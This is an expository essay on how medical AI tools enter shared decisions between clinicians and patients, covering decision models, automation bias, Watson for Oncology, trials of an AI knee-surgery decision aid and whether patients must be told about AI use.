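# AI in Shared Medical Decisions and Whether Clinicians' Oversight of It Is Meaningful

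## Shared decisions in medicine and the AI tools that enter them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that reads scans, estimates risks, suggests treatments or writes text for use in patient care, usually after training on large collections of health data or text. Mesko (2026) reported in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,600 such devices. Many ethicists, medical bodies and regulators hold that this software should inform decisions that clinicians and patients make together, and that the clinician should check its output before it affects the patient. Shared decision-making grew out of a dispute about how much authority doctors should have over patients, while research on how well people oversee automation comes mostly from aviation and industrial process control.

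Suppose a woman has just learned that she has early-stage breast cancer, and nobody has yet asked her what she wants. Her surgeon has looked at the scans and expects to suggest removing the tumour and keeping the breast. But software in the hospital's record system, trained on the outcomes of earlier patients, ranks mastectomy (removal of the whole breast) first.

Who should decide here, and on what grounds, depends on why the software's ranking differs from the surgeon's judgment. The software may have detected a sign of wider disease that the surgeon overlooked, or it may have misread the scan. The surgeon can check for either error by going back to the images or ordering another test. But the ranking may also differ when no facts are in dispute, because it gives more weight to a lower chance of the cancer returning in the breast than to keeping the breast. Further tests can't settle which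 matters more, because that depends on what the patient cares about.

### Three ways to decide on a treatment

For many decades doctors mostly decided for their patients, an approach known as paternalism. Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, wrote that this approach was challenged because of consumerism, the women's movement, patients' rights laws and statistical evidence that patients with similar problems received different treatments depending on where they lived. This variation implied that something other than medical knowledge was influencing doctors' decisions.

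In the early 1980s, rates of surgery for an enlarged but non-cancerous prostate varied widely between US regions. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* attributes this to differences in local urologists' beliefs about its benefits and harms. Later studies found that the operation made urination easier but caused much more incontinence and sexual dysfunction than doctors had realized. Patients who knew about this trade-off wanted, on average, fewer operations than urologists were performing, so the urologists had been applying their own values, probably without noticing.

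One alternative is the "informed" model, in which the doctor informs and the patient chooses. Charles and colleagues compared it with the other models by asking who supplies information, who weighs the options and who decides. *Clinical Decision Making and Outcome in Routine Care* sets out this scheme in full. Under paternalism, the doctor gives the patient the minimum information that consent requires, then deliberates and decides alone or with other doctors. Under the informed model, the doctor provides all the relevant medical information, and the patient weighs the options and decides. In the shared model, the doctor provides information, the patient has to tell the doctor their preferences, and the two weigh the options and decide together. *Asking the right questions* reports the usual complaint against the informed model, that it reduces the professional to a supplier of facts and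 leaves many patients struggling with a choice they cannot make unaided.

In shared decision-making, a clinician and patient compare reasonable options and choose based on the evidence and the patient's informed preferences. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, described how patients move from initial preferences, which they may hold before knowing much, to informed ones, which rest on an accurate idea of what each option involves. They grounded the practice in self-determination and insisted that this does not mean abandoning the patient to decide alone.

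Their model had three conversational steps: choice talk, option talk and decision talk. Five years later Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, revised it after consulting 19 key informants, 153 members of interested research and professional communities, and 316 practising doctors. Critics had found "choice talk" and "option talk" too alike, and had missed any mention of the patient's goals. The revised steps are these:

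- **Team talk.** The clinician makes clear that a choice exists, offers support in making it and asks about the patient's goals. For the woman with breast cancer, this is where she learns that there are two reasonable operations.
- **Option talk.** Clinician and patient compare the alternatives, with their harms and benefits, in terms the patient can follow.
- **Decision talk.** The clinician helps the patient work out what matters most and reach a decision that reflects it. The suggested script is "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision."

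The doctor and patient can return to earlier steps, and the process may take more than one visit. Under this model, no one has to make the whole decision alone. A patient may want to know the options and still prefer to rely on the doctor's recommendation.

In 2012 Elwyn and colleagues cited 86 randomized trials of decision aids, such as booklets, videos and websites, in which patients gained knowledge, felt more confident in their decisions and took a more active part. These trials are better evidence for the aids than for the conversation around them. Some clinicians say they already share decisions, but Elwyn and colleagues noted that patient surveys generally do not support this, and by 2017 most healthcare systems still did not treat shared decision-making as the standard of care. Even doctors sympathetic to the approach adapt it. In *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making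 in Oncology Consultations*, cancer specialists recognized the three steps but described option talk and decision talk as one process. AI is therefore entering consultations where decisions were often not fully shared even without it.

### When the patient's values settle the matter

A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically reasonable options where the better one depends on what the patient values. The term comes from the researcher John Wennberg, who distinguished such care from "effective care", where the evidence of benefit is strong enough that clinicians should offer it to every patient with the condition.

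The standard example is the choice between mastectomy and breast-conserving surgery for breast cancer. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* (Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick, 2009) notes that the two operations lead to roughly comparable mortality but affect quality of life differently. Women weigh body image, sexuality and the risk of local recurrence differently, and no weighting is medically correct. The paper calls this situation dual equipoise, meaning that professional and patient both accept that the options are balanced closely enough for preference to decide.

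They contrasted it with an overweight lorry driver of 50 who smokes and has recently developed diabetes. His doctor does not regard continued smoking as a reasonable option. He and his doctor can still share choices, such as which method of quitting to try or whether to tackle weight before blood pressure, but these choices serve a goal that the doctor thinks the evidence has settled.

The boundary is less firm than the two examples suggest. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* points out that every decision could be called preference-sensitive, because a patient can always choose to do nothing. People may also fail to recognize equipoise where it exists. Experts regard the blood test used to screen men for prostate cancer as a matter of preference, but Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick observed that neither patients nor doctors treat it that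 way.

When care is effective in Wennberg's sense, a more accurate AI tool gets closer to the right answer. In a preference-sensitive decision, even a perfect prediction leaves the choice open, so software that ranks the options must also weight the outcomes. If it uses an average weighting or the developer's guess, the ranking doesn't rest on the patient's own preferences, which was also the problem when urologists advised the prostate patients.

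### What the tools give the clinician

Most of these tools are clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information, a prediction or a recommendation about a particular patient. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes conventional systems, which match the patient's characteristics to stored medical knowledge, from AI-based ones, which apply a model trained on patient data. A trained model can pick up patterns that nobody intended. The paper cites a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well on X-rays but did badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognize the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive-care patients.

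**Image readers** mark a suspicious area on a scan, sort scans by urgency or propose a diagnosis. They make up most of the market. Radiology accounted for 76% of the more than 1,500 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by April 2026, according to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*. The clinician has the same scan and can, in principle, check what the software marked.

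**Risk scores** give a probability or a category, such as the chance that a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians often have nothing they can look at to check the score directly. In 2025 the FDA authorized TriVerity, a test that measures the activity of immune-response genes in a blood sample and uses an algorithm to help determine whether a patient has a bacterial infection, a viral infection, or neither. An emergency doctor can compare the result with the patient's condition and other tests but cannot redo the calculation by eye.

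**Treatment recommenders** go further and propose what to do, as the software in the breast cancer example does. BioSpace describes authorized devices as generally moving from detection through triage and diagnosis towards treatment guidance. This brings them closer to decisions where the patient's values count.

**Large language models** are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. A clinician can ask one for possible diagnoses or a summary of the options. Its answers can vary from one occasion to the next, and it can produce fluent but false statements. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of these models in infectious disease consultations, warns that such statements are easy to overlook.

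**Note-writing and message-drafting tools** mostly use the same technology. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and writes the record, and a drafting tool proposes a reply to a patient's message. Neither has to recommend anything, but a scribe that leaves out an allergy can harm the patient months later. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sees all these tools as changing the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output.

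Patients might overestimate what authorization shows about these products. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A clinician may therefore know how accurate a tool was in testing but have no evidence that using it helps patients.

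### In, on and out of the loop

The same software can run with more or less human involvement. For example, a program that renews repeat prescriptions has a human in the loop if a doctor must approve each renewal before it takes effect. If the program issues renewals itself while a pharmacist watches and can step in, the human is on the loop. If it issues them and nobody follows individual cases, the human is out of the loop, though someone may still audit the results later.

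*Proposed Policy Positions*, a 2026 document from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), calls "human-in-the-loop" a concept that is "widely endorsed but poorly defined". AMIA proposes to distinguish the clinical loop, in which a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output, from the loops for designing a tool, approving its deployment and monitoring it afterwards. For example, a hospital can have a doctor review every output without anyone checking whether the tool's accuracy has declined.

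A human in the loop does not guarantee a shared decision either. The surgeon could carefully review the software's ranking, reject it and book the other operation without asking the patient anything.

Regulators and professional bodies nonetheless give considerable weight to the human's role. AMIA wants the highest regulatory scrutiny for fully autonomous systems and notes that people generally see clinician-mediated tools as lower risk. The FDA is considering a similar approach to generative AI, which produces new text or images. Its August 2026 discussion paper raises the idea of grading devices by their autonomy and by the harm a wrong output could do. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating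 GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the range runs from a purely informational health risk score to software that prescribes medication by itself.

### How a check can fail

Treating a tool as safer because a clinician reviews it makes sense if the clinician would notice the tool's errors. Research on automation gives two main reasons to doubt that they would.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it is usually right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists a generally reliable system, many concurrent tasks and the end of a shift as the conditions in which people are least likely to catch an error. A radiologist working under these conditions might spend only a few seconds on a scan that the program has marked as normal.

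Automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than the evidence for it warrants. A clinician with this bias may examine a case properly and still defer to the advice. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study in which radiologists misclassified mammograms when a supposed AI program suggested the wrong answer.

The resulting mistakes are called commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, often print a diagnosis along with the trace. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of incorrect printed diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, such as ordering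 a harmful dose because prescribing software showed no alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) studied both kinds of error with prescribing software.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, broadly links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes errors of both kinds to automation bias and treats bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to each. The overlap seems real, but whether the clinician failed to look or looked and deferred still matters because the remedies differ. More time might help a radiologist who is skimming. It may do little for the people Lyell and colleagues describe from earlier research, who gathered all the information they needed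 to spot the error and still followed the wrong advice.

Arguments about medical AI often conflate two questions that need different kinds of answer. The first is whether AI should supplement clinical judgement, leaving the decision with clinician and patient, or should sometimes replace it. The answer depends partly on accuracy and partly on value judgements about who should be responsible for a decision and whose preferences should shape it. The second is whether the clinician's check catches wrong outputs often enough to protect patients. Observation and experiment can answer this for a given tool in a given clinic.

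If surgeons in a hospital approve nearly everything the software ranks first, including its mistakes, it is wrong to claim that patients there are safe because a surgeon reviews each case. Someone could still firmly believe that the surgeon and the patient should have the last word on the operation.

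## How an AI output becomes part of a shared decision

Software can influence a treatment decision at several points before anyone makes a choice. For a patient with a badly worn knee who is considering a replacement, exercise, weight loss, injections and surgery are all reasonable options. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin have tested an AI tool for this decision, Joint Insights from the company OM1, in two randomized trials. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, a decision aid that combines teaching material about arthritis, questions about the patient's preferences and a personal forecast of the results of surgery.

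### From patient data to a choice

The tool first needs data. The patient answers questions about pain, stiffness and mental health, and the clinic adds age, weight, smoking, other illnesses, the X-ray grade of the arthritis and recent hospital visits. The clinician must check that these entries are right and that the model suits the patient. The knee model, for example, works only for people aged 45 to 89 within a certain weight range. Some relevant facts may never be entered into the software, such as that a patient has to look after her disabled husband during the weeks she would be on crutches.

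Next, the software predicts outcomes. The knee model was trained on the records of more than 700,000 people who had the operation. It estimates the chance that the patient's knee will improve noticeably and the chance of complications such as infection, a blood clot in the lung or death. Given one patient who improved and one who didn't, it rated the first one's chances higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For complications the figure was 72%. The forecasts are informative but will mislead a fair number of patients.

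Those percentages also don't show whether 80% of patients with an 80% forecast actually improve. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, warn that a score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean a probability of 82%. Before quoting such a number to a patient, the clinician needs to know which outcome it refers to, over what period and in which population, and whether earlier predictions matched what happened.

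The clinician then sets out the options, because someone has to judge which treatments make sense for this patient. Software can help by retrieving guidelines, but if it leaves out an option, nobody may think to mention it. The knee tool's teaching material covers treatments other than surgery, but its model was trained only on data from people who had surgery, so it cannot predict how the patient would do without an operation. A patient who sees a precise figure for the operation and a general description of physiotherapy doesn't have a fair comparison.

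Only the patient can say what matters to them. The knee tool includes questions about how much lasting pain relief they want, whether they are ready to take time off to recover and how much surgical risk they accept. Other software predicts preferences from people's records and past choices. Di Palma and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 67 studies in which many systems predicted patients' preferences but few helped patients think about them. They hold that when a patient can speak, a predicted preference should prompt a question and never settle the decision. Past choices may reflect circumstances that no longer apply.

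Clinician and patient then discuss all this. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, list what the doctor must be able to do at this point:

- understand the patient's condition and how the possible treatments relate to it;
- trust the source of the evidence;
- understand the benefits and harms and the trade-offs between them;
- explain all this clearly and invite the patient to weigh it up together.

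Gundersen and Bærøe argue that doctors who can't tell how the software reached its result will struggle with every item on the list and end up asking for blind trust. This seems too strong as a general rule. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) points out that doctors used aspirin for a long time without knowing how it worked, and justified it by trial results. But a doctor who relies on trial results still has to know what the trials measured and whether they included patients like the one being treated.

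Software can also be used during the discussion, for example to put the forecast into plain language or answer follow-up questions. Asking a large language model to check its own answers is a poor safeguard. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test in which ten such models were asked "Are you sure?" without being given new clinical information. Their diagnoses became less accurate overall because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

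Finally, clinician and patient agree on a plan. The main danger is that they simply accept whatever the software put first. They may also treat the choice as settled when much is still uncertain. Di Palma and colleagues want the plan to state who will review it and either when or after what change in the patient's condition.

### One prediction, opposite choices

Suppose software compares two cancer treatments and everyone accepts its figures. With option A, 80% of patients survive, and 30% of survivors have a lasting complication. With option B, 74% survive, but only 5% of survivors have the complication.

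Multiplying these out gives the chance of each result. With A, the patient has a 56% chance of surviving in good health, a 24% chance of surviving with the complication and a 20% chance of dying. With B, the chances are 70.3%, 3.7% and 26%.

To compare the two, we need to know how bad the complication would be for this patient. Decision analysts use a scale on which healthy survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Survival with the complication gets a value *u*, usually somewhere in between. Each option's score is the sum of its results, with each value multiplied by its probability:

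- Option A: (0.56 × 1) + (0.24 × *u*) + (0.20 × 0) = 0.56 + 0.24*u*
- Option B: (0.703 × 1) + (0.037 × *u*) + (0.26 × 0) = 0.703 + 0.037*u*

A scores higher when 0.203*u* is greater than 0.143, which means when *u* is above about 0.70.

| Value of survival with the complication (*u*) | Score of A | Score of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no worse than good health) | 0.80 | 0.74 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.74 | A |
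| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.72 | B |
| 0 (as bad as death) | 0.56 | 0.70 | B |

One way to find *u* is the standard gamble. The patient imagines living with the complication and being offered a treatment that will either cure it or kill them. Two patients with the same tumour and the same forecast could respond differently. One who would accept at most a 10% risk of death has a *u* of 0.9 and does better with A, while one who would accept up to 50% has a *u* of 0.5 and does better with B.

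Researchers tried this method long before the current wave of AI. *Medical communication and technology* describes a computerized aid for people with atrial fibrillation choosing between warfarin and aspirin to reduce their risk of stroke. One version used the standard gamble to assess each patient's values, combined them with the patient's risks in a decision analysis and showed the patient the result.

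A similar conflict arises in cancer of the larynx. In *The Ethical Implications of Shared Medical Decision Making*, Shahar (2021) describes a study in which many people would have preferred radiation to surgery to keep their speech, even if radiation slightly lowered their chance of surviving five years. Doctors were not offering radiation as the standard treatment at the time.

The example also shows when a wrong prediction matters. If only 20% of A's survivors really had the complication, the threshold for *u* would fall from about 0.70 to about 0.51. A patient with a *u* of 0.6 would then do better with A than B, but patients at 0.9 and 0.3 should choose as before. So a clinician who doubts one of the software's figures can check whether a plausible correction would change the answer for this patient, and the doubt is less urgent if it wouldn't.

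A single number is a crude summary of what someone cares about. People may adapt to a complication better than they expect, and Shahar notes that the wording of a question can change what patients and doctors choose.

### Watson for Oncology and "computer knows best"

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system from the 2010s, became the standard example of software that ranked treatments without any input about the patient's values. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how it worked. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system, which also drew on more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks. Watson took details such as age, cancer stage, test results and other illnesses from the patient's record, and the doctor checked and completed them. It then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (for consideration)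 and red (not recommended), with links to the evidence. It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning.

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the ethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that Watson's way of ranking treatments threatened shared decision-making. She wrote that it ranked them by one fixed goal, which she described as maximizing lifespan, and that nothing in the ranking encouraged doctor or patient to see that it rested on a value judgement. They might think the computer had found the right answer, and the paternalism of "doctor knows best" could then return in the form of "computer knows best".

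In the example above, ranking by survival alone is the same as setting *u* at 1 for everyone. The software would put A first for all patients, including those who would much rather have B. The doctor could still ask about their values afterwards, and IBM advertised Watson as a way to make choices together with patients. McDougall did not think this was enough, because the patient would only be reacting to a list already ranked according to someone else's priorities.

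McDougall proposed value-flexible design, in which software takes in the individual patient's values and uses them to rank the options. This goes beyond building widely shared values such as privacy or fairness into a system. The doctor and patient would enter *u*, or answer questions that reveal it, and the ranking of A and B could reverse. McDougall hoped that such tools would improve on ordinary practice by prompting the conversations about goals that many doctors skip.

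In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that Watson was no such threat. He argued that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, and that Watson was only machine learning, but a fixed goal causes the same problem whatever we call the software. He also argued that machine learning is especially good at personalizing care and could take account of patients' values better than overworked oncologists do. Watson didn't do this, so the argument doesn't defend it, and McDougall largely agrees that software could. The argument also conflates personalizing predictions with accounting for a patient's values. More data about a patient can make the 80% and 74% figures more accurate, but that alone won't show how much the patient would mind the complication.

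Di Nucci's better objection is that Watson gave advice and left the decision to doctor and patient. He argued that respect for autonomy requires involving patients in the decision, but not in producing the medical evidence. Doctors have always presented patients with ranked options too, so the worry isn't specific to machines. He also suspected that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical, and therefore a worse basis for a shared decision.

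On this view, the patient should receive the facts first and add their values later. That would work well for software that only reported the chances of survival and complications. But a ranking already reflects a view about how to weigh survival against complications, so it isn't purely medical advice. Di Nucci and colleagues come closer to admitting this in their later chapter. They still distinguish decision support from decision-making, but note that Watson supported doctors by working out its own answer to the question the doctors faced. Hospitals could therefore give it anything from very little say to full control.

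McDougall's rejoinder (2019), *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, rejected the charge of technological alarmism and repeated that such systems bring opportunities as well as risks. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* agrees with McDougall about the problem, which it calls "machine paternalism", but considers value-flexible design unnecessary. It argues that doctors can correct for the software's goal themselves if they understand it, explain it and ask what matters to the patient. This is right in principle. A surgeon who knows that the software only counts survival can tell the patient that B leaves far fewer people with the complication. But this depends on busy doctors having that conversation, and according to patient surveys, they often don't.

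Gundersen and Bærøe raise a related objection to the "ordinary evidence model", in which AI output is like any other test result and the doctor's professional judgement makes its use ethical. They argue that doctors have no control over choices made during development. They prefer a collaborative model for most medical AI, in which developers and doctors design the system together, and want a wider public debate about technology that would fundamentally change the conditions for shared decisions.

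Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed testing some of this by measuring how well patients' choices match their values when a system like Watson is used. Researchers already measure this value-congruence when they evaluate decision aids. If patients who strongly wanted to avoid the complication chose A more often when the software ranked A first, McDougall's worry would have empirical support. If the ranking made no difference, Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decision would look sufficient.

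The early tests of Watson measured how often it agreed with oncologists. Di Nucci and colleagues report two studies from 2017. In India, agreement was 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. In Thailand, it was 83% overall, with a low of 76% for breast cancer. IBM funded the Indian study, and IBM employees co-authored the Thai one. Both studies counted a case as agreement if the oncologists' choice was anywhere in Watson's green or amber list.

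Agreement of this kind could at most show that Watson might save oncologists some time. It can't show that Watson gave better advice than they did, since any improvement on their choices would have counted as disagreement. It also shows nothing about patients' values. If the oncologists and Watson both chose treatments mainly for survival, they could agree in every case and still recommend the wrong operation to someone who cared more about speech. Some of the disagreement in Thailand came from local doctors' preference for guidelines from outside the US, which suggests that Watson's recommendations reflected American practice as well as medical knowledge.

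### The computer as a third participant

Several authors now describe decisions with AI as involving three parties: patient, clinician and computer. They disagree about what the computer should do with the patient's values.

Shahar gives AI the largest role. Shahar argues that people are bad at estimating probabilities and even worse at combining many of them with a patient's preferences. In one study, doctors overestimated the chance of cancer after a positive test about tenfold. In another, teaching doctors to estimate probabilities better did not change how they treated patients. Shahar therefore considers it an ethical failing to leave the calculation to the doctor or, worse, to the patient in the name of informed consent.

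Under Shahar's model, the doctor identifies the patient's condition and the relevant options, and oversees the questions that establish the patient's preferences. The computer calculates which option is best given those preferences. The doctor explains the result, and the doctor and patient then vary the medical figures and the patient's values to see whether the answer changes. The method is essentially the calculation with *u*, extended to many outcomes and long periods. Shahar limits the model to non-emergency decisions where there is enough time and more than one option, the likely outcomes are known, and doctors can elicit preferences that could affect the choice.

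Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the doctor-patient relationship*, also describe a triad but are more wary of it. They argue that the software's suggestions shape the decisions of both doctor and patient, that some uses of AI encourage paternalism, and that the doctor's autonomy needs protection as well as the patient's. A surgeon who feels unable to go against the ranking can't offer the patient much of a choice.

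*AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) describes a framework in which the computer's main task is explanation. Generative AI is meant to explain why an output matters for this patient, which the framework distinguishes from the technical question of how the system produced it. The process has four phases. First, the system collects data, evidence and the patient's goals. Second, it writes a report for the clinician and a simpler explanation for the patient. Third, the patient and clinician question and adjust these, with the old and new versions shown side by side. Fourth, they decide, and the software records their reasons.

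In one example, an 82-year-old has a stroke from a blocked brain artery and might have a procedure to remove the clot. The patient and family want to preserve the patient's independence. The software might estimate that the procedure raises the chance of living independently from 25% to 50%, with a 10% risk of bleeding in the brain. The patient asks about recovery, receives a revised explanation and chooses the procedure.

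This stroke case is an odd choice because doctors have to treat such strokes fast, and the patient already has mild cognitive impairment and may now have trouble speaking. Shahar's conditions would exclude it. A fluent explanation may also make a doubtful forecast more convincing without making it more accurate. As'ad and colleagues want the software to cite guidelines or studies for each explanation and flag conflicts between its components, but they do not describe the safeguards in detail and have not tested the framework.

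Di Palma and colleagues are the most insistent on keeping prediction and preference apart. They built their framework from 21 clinical, ethical and legal sources, and it comes down to five questions about any decision made with AI:

- What influence did the system have on the recommendation?
- How did someone check and challenge its output?
- Whose preferences informed the choice?
- How will uncertainty affect what happens next?
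- Who is responsible for follow-up?

In this framework, the AI can change what the patient and clinician see and how certain it looks, but it is not an equal partner. The hospital matters too, because a clinician needs time and information to inspect an output. The evidence for the framework is thin. One author did all the coding, nobody kept a complete log of the sources considered, and, according to the paper, the framework still needs clinical validation.

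Shahar would put the patient's values into the calculation, As'ad and colleagues would mostly use them to shape the explanation, and Di Palma and colleagues want above all to hear them from the patient. These aims are compatible for a simple choice between A and B, where anyone can check the arithmetic. With dozens of possible outcomes over many years, there is much more reason to let a computer do the calculation, but also much more reason to worry, as Di Nucci does, that nobody in the room will be able to follow it.

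### What trials of AI decision aids have found

Researchers have written about these proposals far more than they have tested them. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026), in *AI and shared decision-making*, systematically reviewed publications up to June 2025. Their abstract lists 66 included studies, but their results section lists 78. The larger number seems right, since it fits the percentages in both places. The studies included 30 conceptual papers, 20 observational studies (mostly of patients' and doctors' attitudes), 18 reviews, six protocols for future studies and only six experiments. An earlier review by Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for collaborative care planning*, found 39 publications and concluded that AI systems for shared decisions were still at an early stage.

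The two Texas trials of the knee tool are among the few that measured the quality of decisions. In both, all patients received the teaching material, but only the intervention group received the preference questions and the personal forecast. The main outcome was a score out of 100 based on patients' answers to five questions about the decision process, such as whether the clinician offered a choice, discussed pros and cons, and asked what the patient wanted.

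Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, analysed 129 patients. The average score was 68.9 with the full tool and 48.8 with teaching material alone. On CollaboRATE, a short survey about how much effort the clinician made to explain the issues and include what mattered to the patient, 12% of patients with the full tool gave less than the maximum rating, compared with 47% in the other group.

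The 2025 trial enrolled 201 patients between February 2021 and November 2022. The decision score was again higher with the full tool, at 84.4 against 71.4. Patients with the full tool also felt less conflicted about the decision and regretted it less after six to nine months. Of these patients, 91% received the treatment they had said they preferred, compared with 76% of the others. Consultations took about the same time, at 24.0 and 22.5 minutes. But CollaboRATE scores showed no clear difference, so the trial did not replicate the earlier finding that patients felt more included.

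The difference in knee scores after six to nine months looks implausibly large. Patients with the full tool rated their knees at 69.5 out of 100 on average, and the others at 47.0. More people in the first group had surgery (25 against 15), but ten extra operations among about 100 patients could raise the average by at most ten points, even if each one took a knee from the worst possible score to the best. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the tool made patients more engaged, more realistic and better at sticking to their treatment. It may have, but the patients knew which group they were in and rated their own knees, and the 2021 trial found a difference of only about five points. It would be unwise to expect such a large benefit elsewhere without a replication.

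Neither trial can show how much the AI contributed. The full tool also asked patients about their preferences and gave them and their surgeon a report to discuss, and a paper questionnaire might have done much of this. Both trials took place at the same clinic, with surgeons who knew which patients had the full tool. Matching the treatment to the patient's stated preference is also a weaker standard than value-congruence, since a patient might have formed that preference by deferring to the forecast.

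The measured benefit of a decision aid can depend heavily on the comparison group. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* reports a trial in which a web-based aid, not described as AI, did not reduce decisional conflict compared with good standard care. Women in both groups already felt well informed. Two earlier trials that compared similar aids with enhanced standard care also found no significant difference in decisional conflict.

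The knee trials tested a statistical forecasting model, so they don't show whether a large language model would help or mislead patients in the same conversation. For future trials, Di Palma and colleagues recommend comparing AI-assisted care both with usual care and with a well-designed decision aid that has no AI. A further comparison could follow the old atrial fibrillation trial, in which one group received personal risks and benefits, a second also had their values included in a calculation, and a third received advice from a doctor who used paper guidelines. Repeating this design with a modern system could test whether putting the patient's values into the software, as McDougall proposed, leads to better choices than talking about them.

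## What patients are told about the AI and what they can contest

A patient can catch some mistakes that both the software and the surgeon would miss. The knee tool's forecast depends partly on whether the patient smokes. If her record still lists her as a smoker five years after she quit, she may be the only one who knows the forecast uses a false entry. She can also say what she cares about, ask why surgery was judged the better option, and consult another surgeon.

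A patient can't check the model, but her questions may show whether anyone else has. A surgeon who cannot tell her which outcome the model's percentage refers to, or whether the model suits someone of her age, has probably not examined the forecast closely. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues for telling patients about AI on practical grounds, because those who know can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. It adds that hospitals rarely tell patients when AI has contributed materially to a finding.

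A second opinion helps most when it is independent. If the second surgeon uses the same software as the first, or reads the first surgeon's report before looking at the X-ray, both may make the same mistake.

### Telling, agreeing and contesting

Disclosure means telling patients that AI is used in their care and what it does. Consent is the patient's informed permission for that care. Contestability is the patient's practical ability to challenge a recommendation and have it reviewed by someone who can change it.

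A hospital can mention AI deep in an admission form and collect a signature, yet have nobody to hear an objection. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, writes that "consent is not contestability". Yu wants patients to know where AI enters their care, which decisions it can influence and which remain under human control. Yu also wants them to be able to question a recommendation after they have agreed to it, and to obtain a human review or a further clinical assessment.

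### Must clinicians disclose?

Most ethicists who have written on the question think clinicians must tell patients when they use AI. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, set out four arguments for this view and rejected all of them. The paper covers only decision-support models that stop learning before they reach the clinic. Hatherley considers whether clinicians do something wrong by not disclosing their use of these models, and leaves open whether disclosure might be wise or admirable.

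According to the argument from risk, patients should be told about the AI so that they can accept or decline substantial dangers. Attackers could feed the software doctored images, its accuracy could drop in a new hospital, and it could perform worse for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks the danger from attackers is exaggerated, because they are more likely to want to defraud insurers than to harm patients, and simple detectors are good at spotting doctored images. If a system is unreliable, Hatherley argues, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it rather than ask patients to accept the danger, which shifts responsibility away from the people who could fix it. On bias, Hatherley replies that doctors don't have to disclose their own biases to patients.

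Defenders of disclosure reply that biased software is worse than a biased doctor, because its workings are opaque and its users grow complacent. Hatherley answers that experts often reject algorithmic advice too readily, a tendency known as algorithmic aversion. Which tendency is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tools. The point about unreliable systems is persuasive, but it doesn't cover reliable ones. Doctors tell patients about the side effects of approved drugs, so showing that a tool is good enough to use doesn't show that its remaining risks can go unmentioned.

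The rights-based argument for disclosure is that patients have a right to refuse AI, which they can't exercise if they don't know it's being used. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm derive this right from a more general right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a fear that a few companies will monopolize diagnosis. Hatherley objects that this would allow patients to refuse almost anything. For example, people have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers influence treatment to control costs, but that doesn't give them a right to opt out of it. A narrower right to refuse care performed entirely by AI would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't apply when a clinician uses AI only for support.

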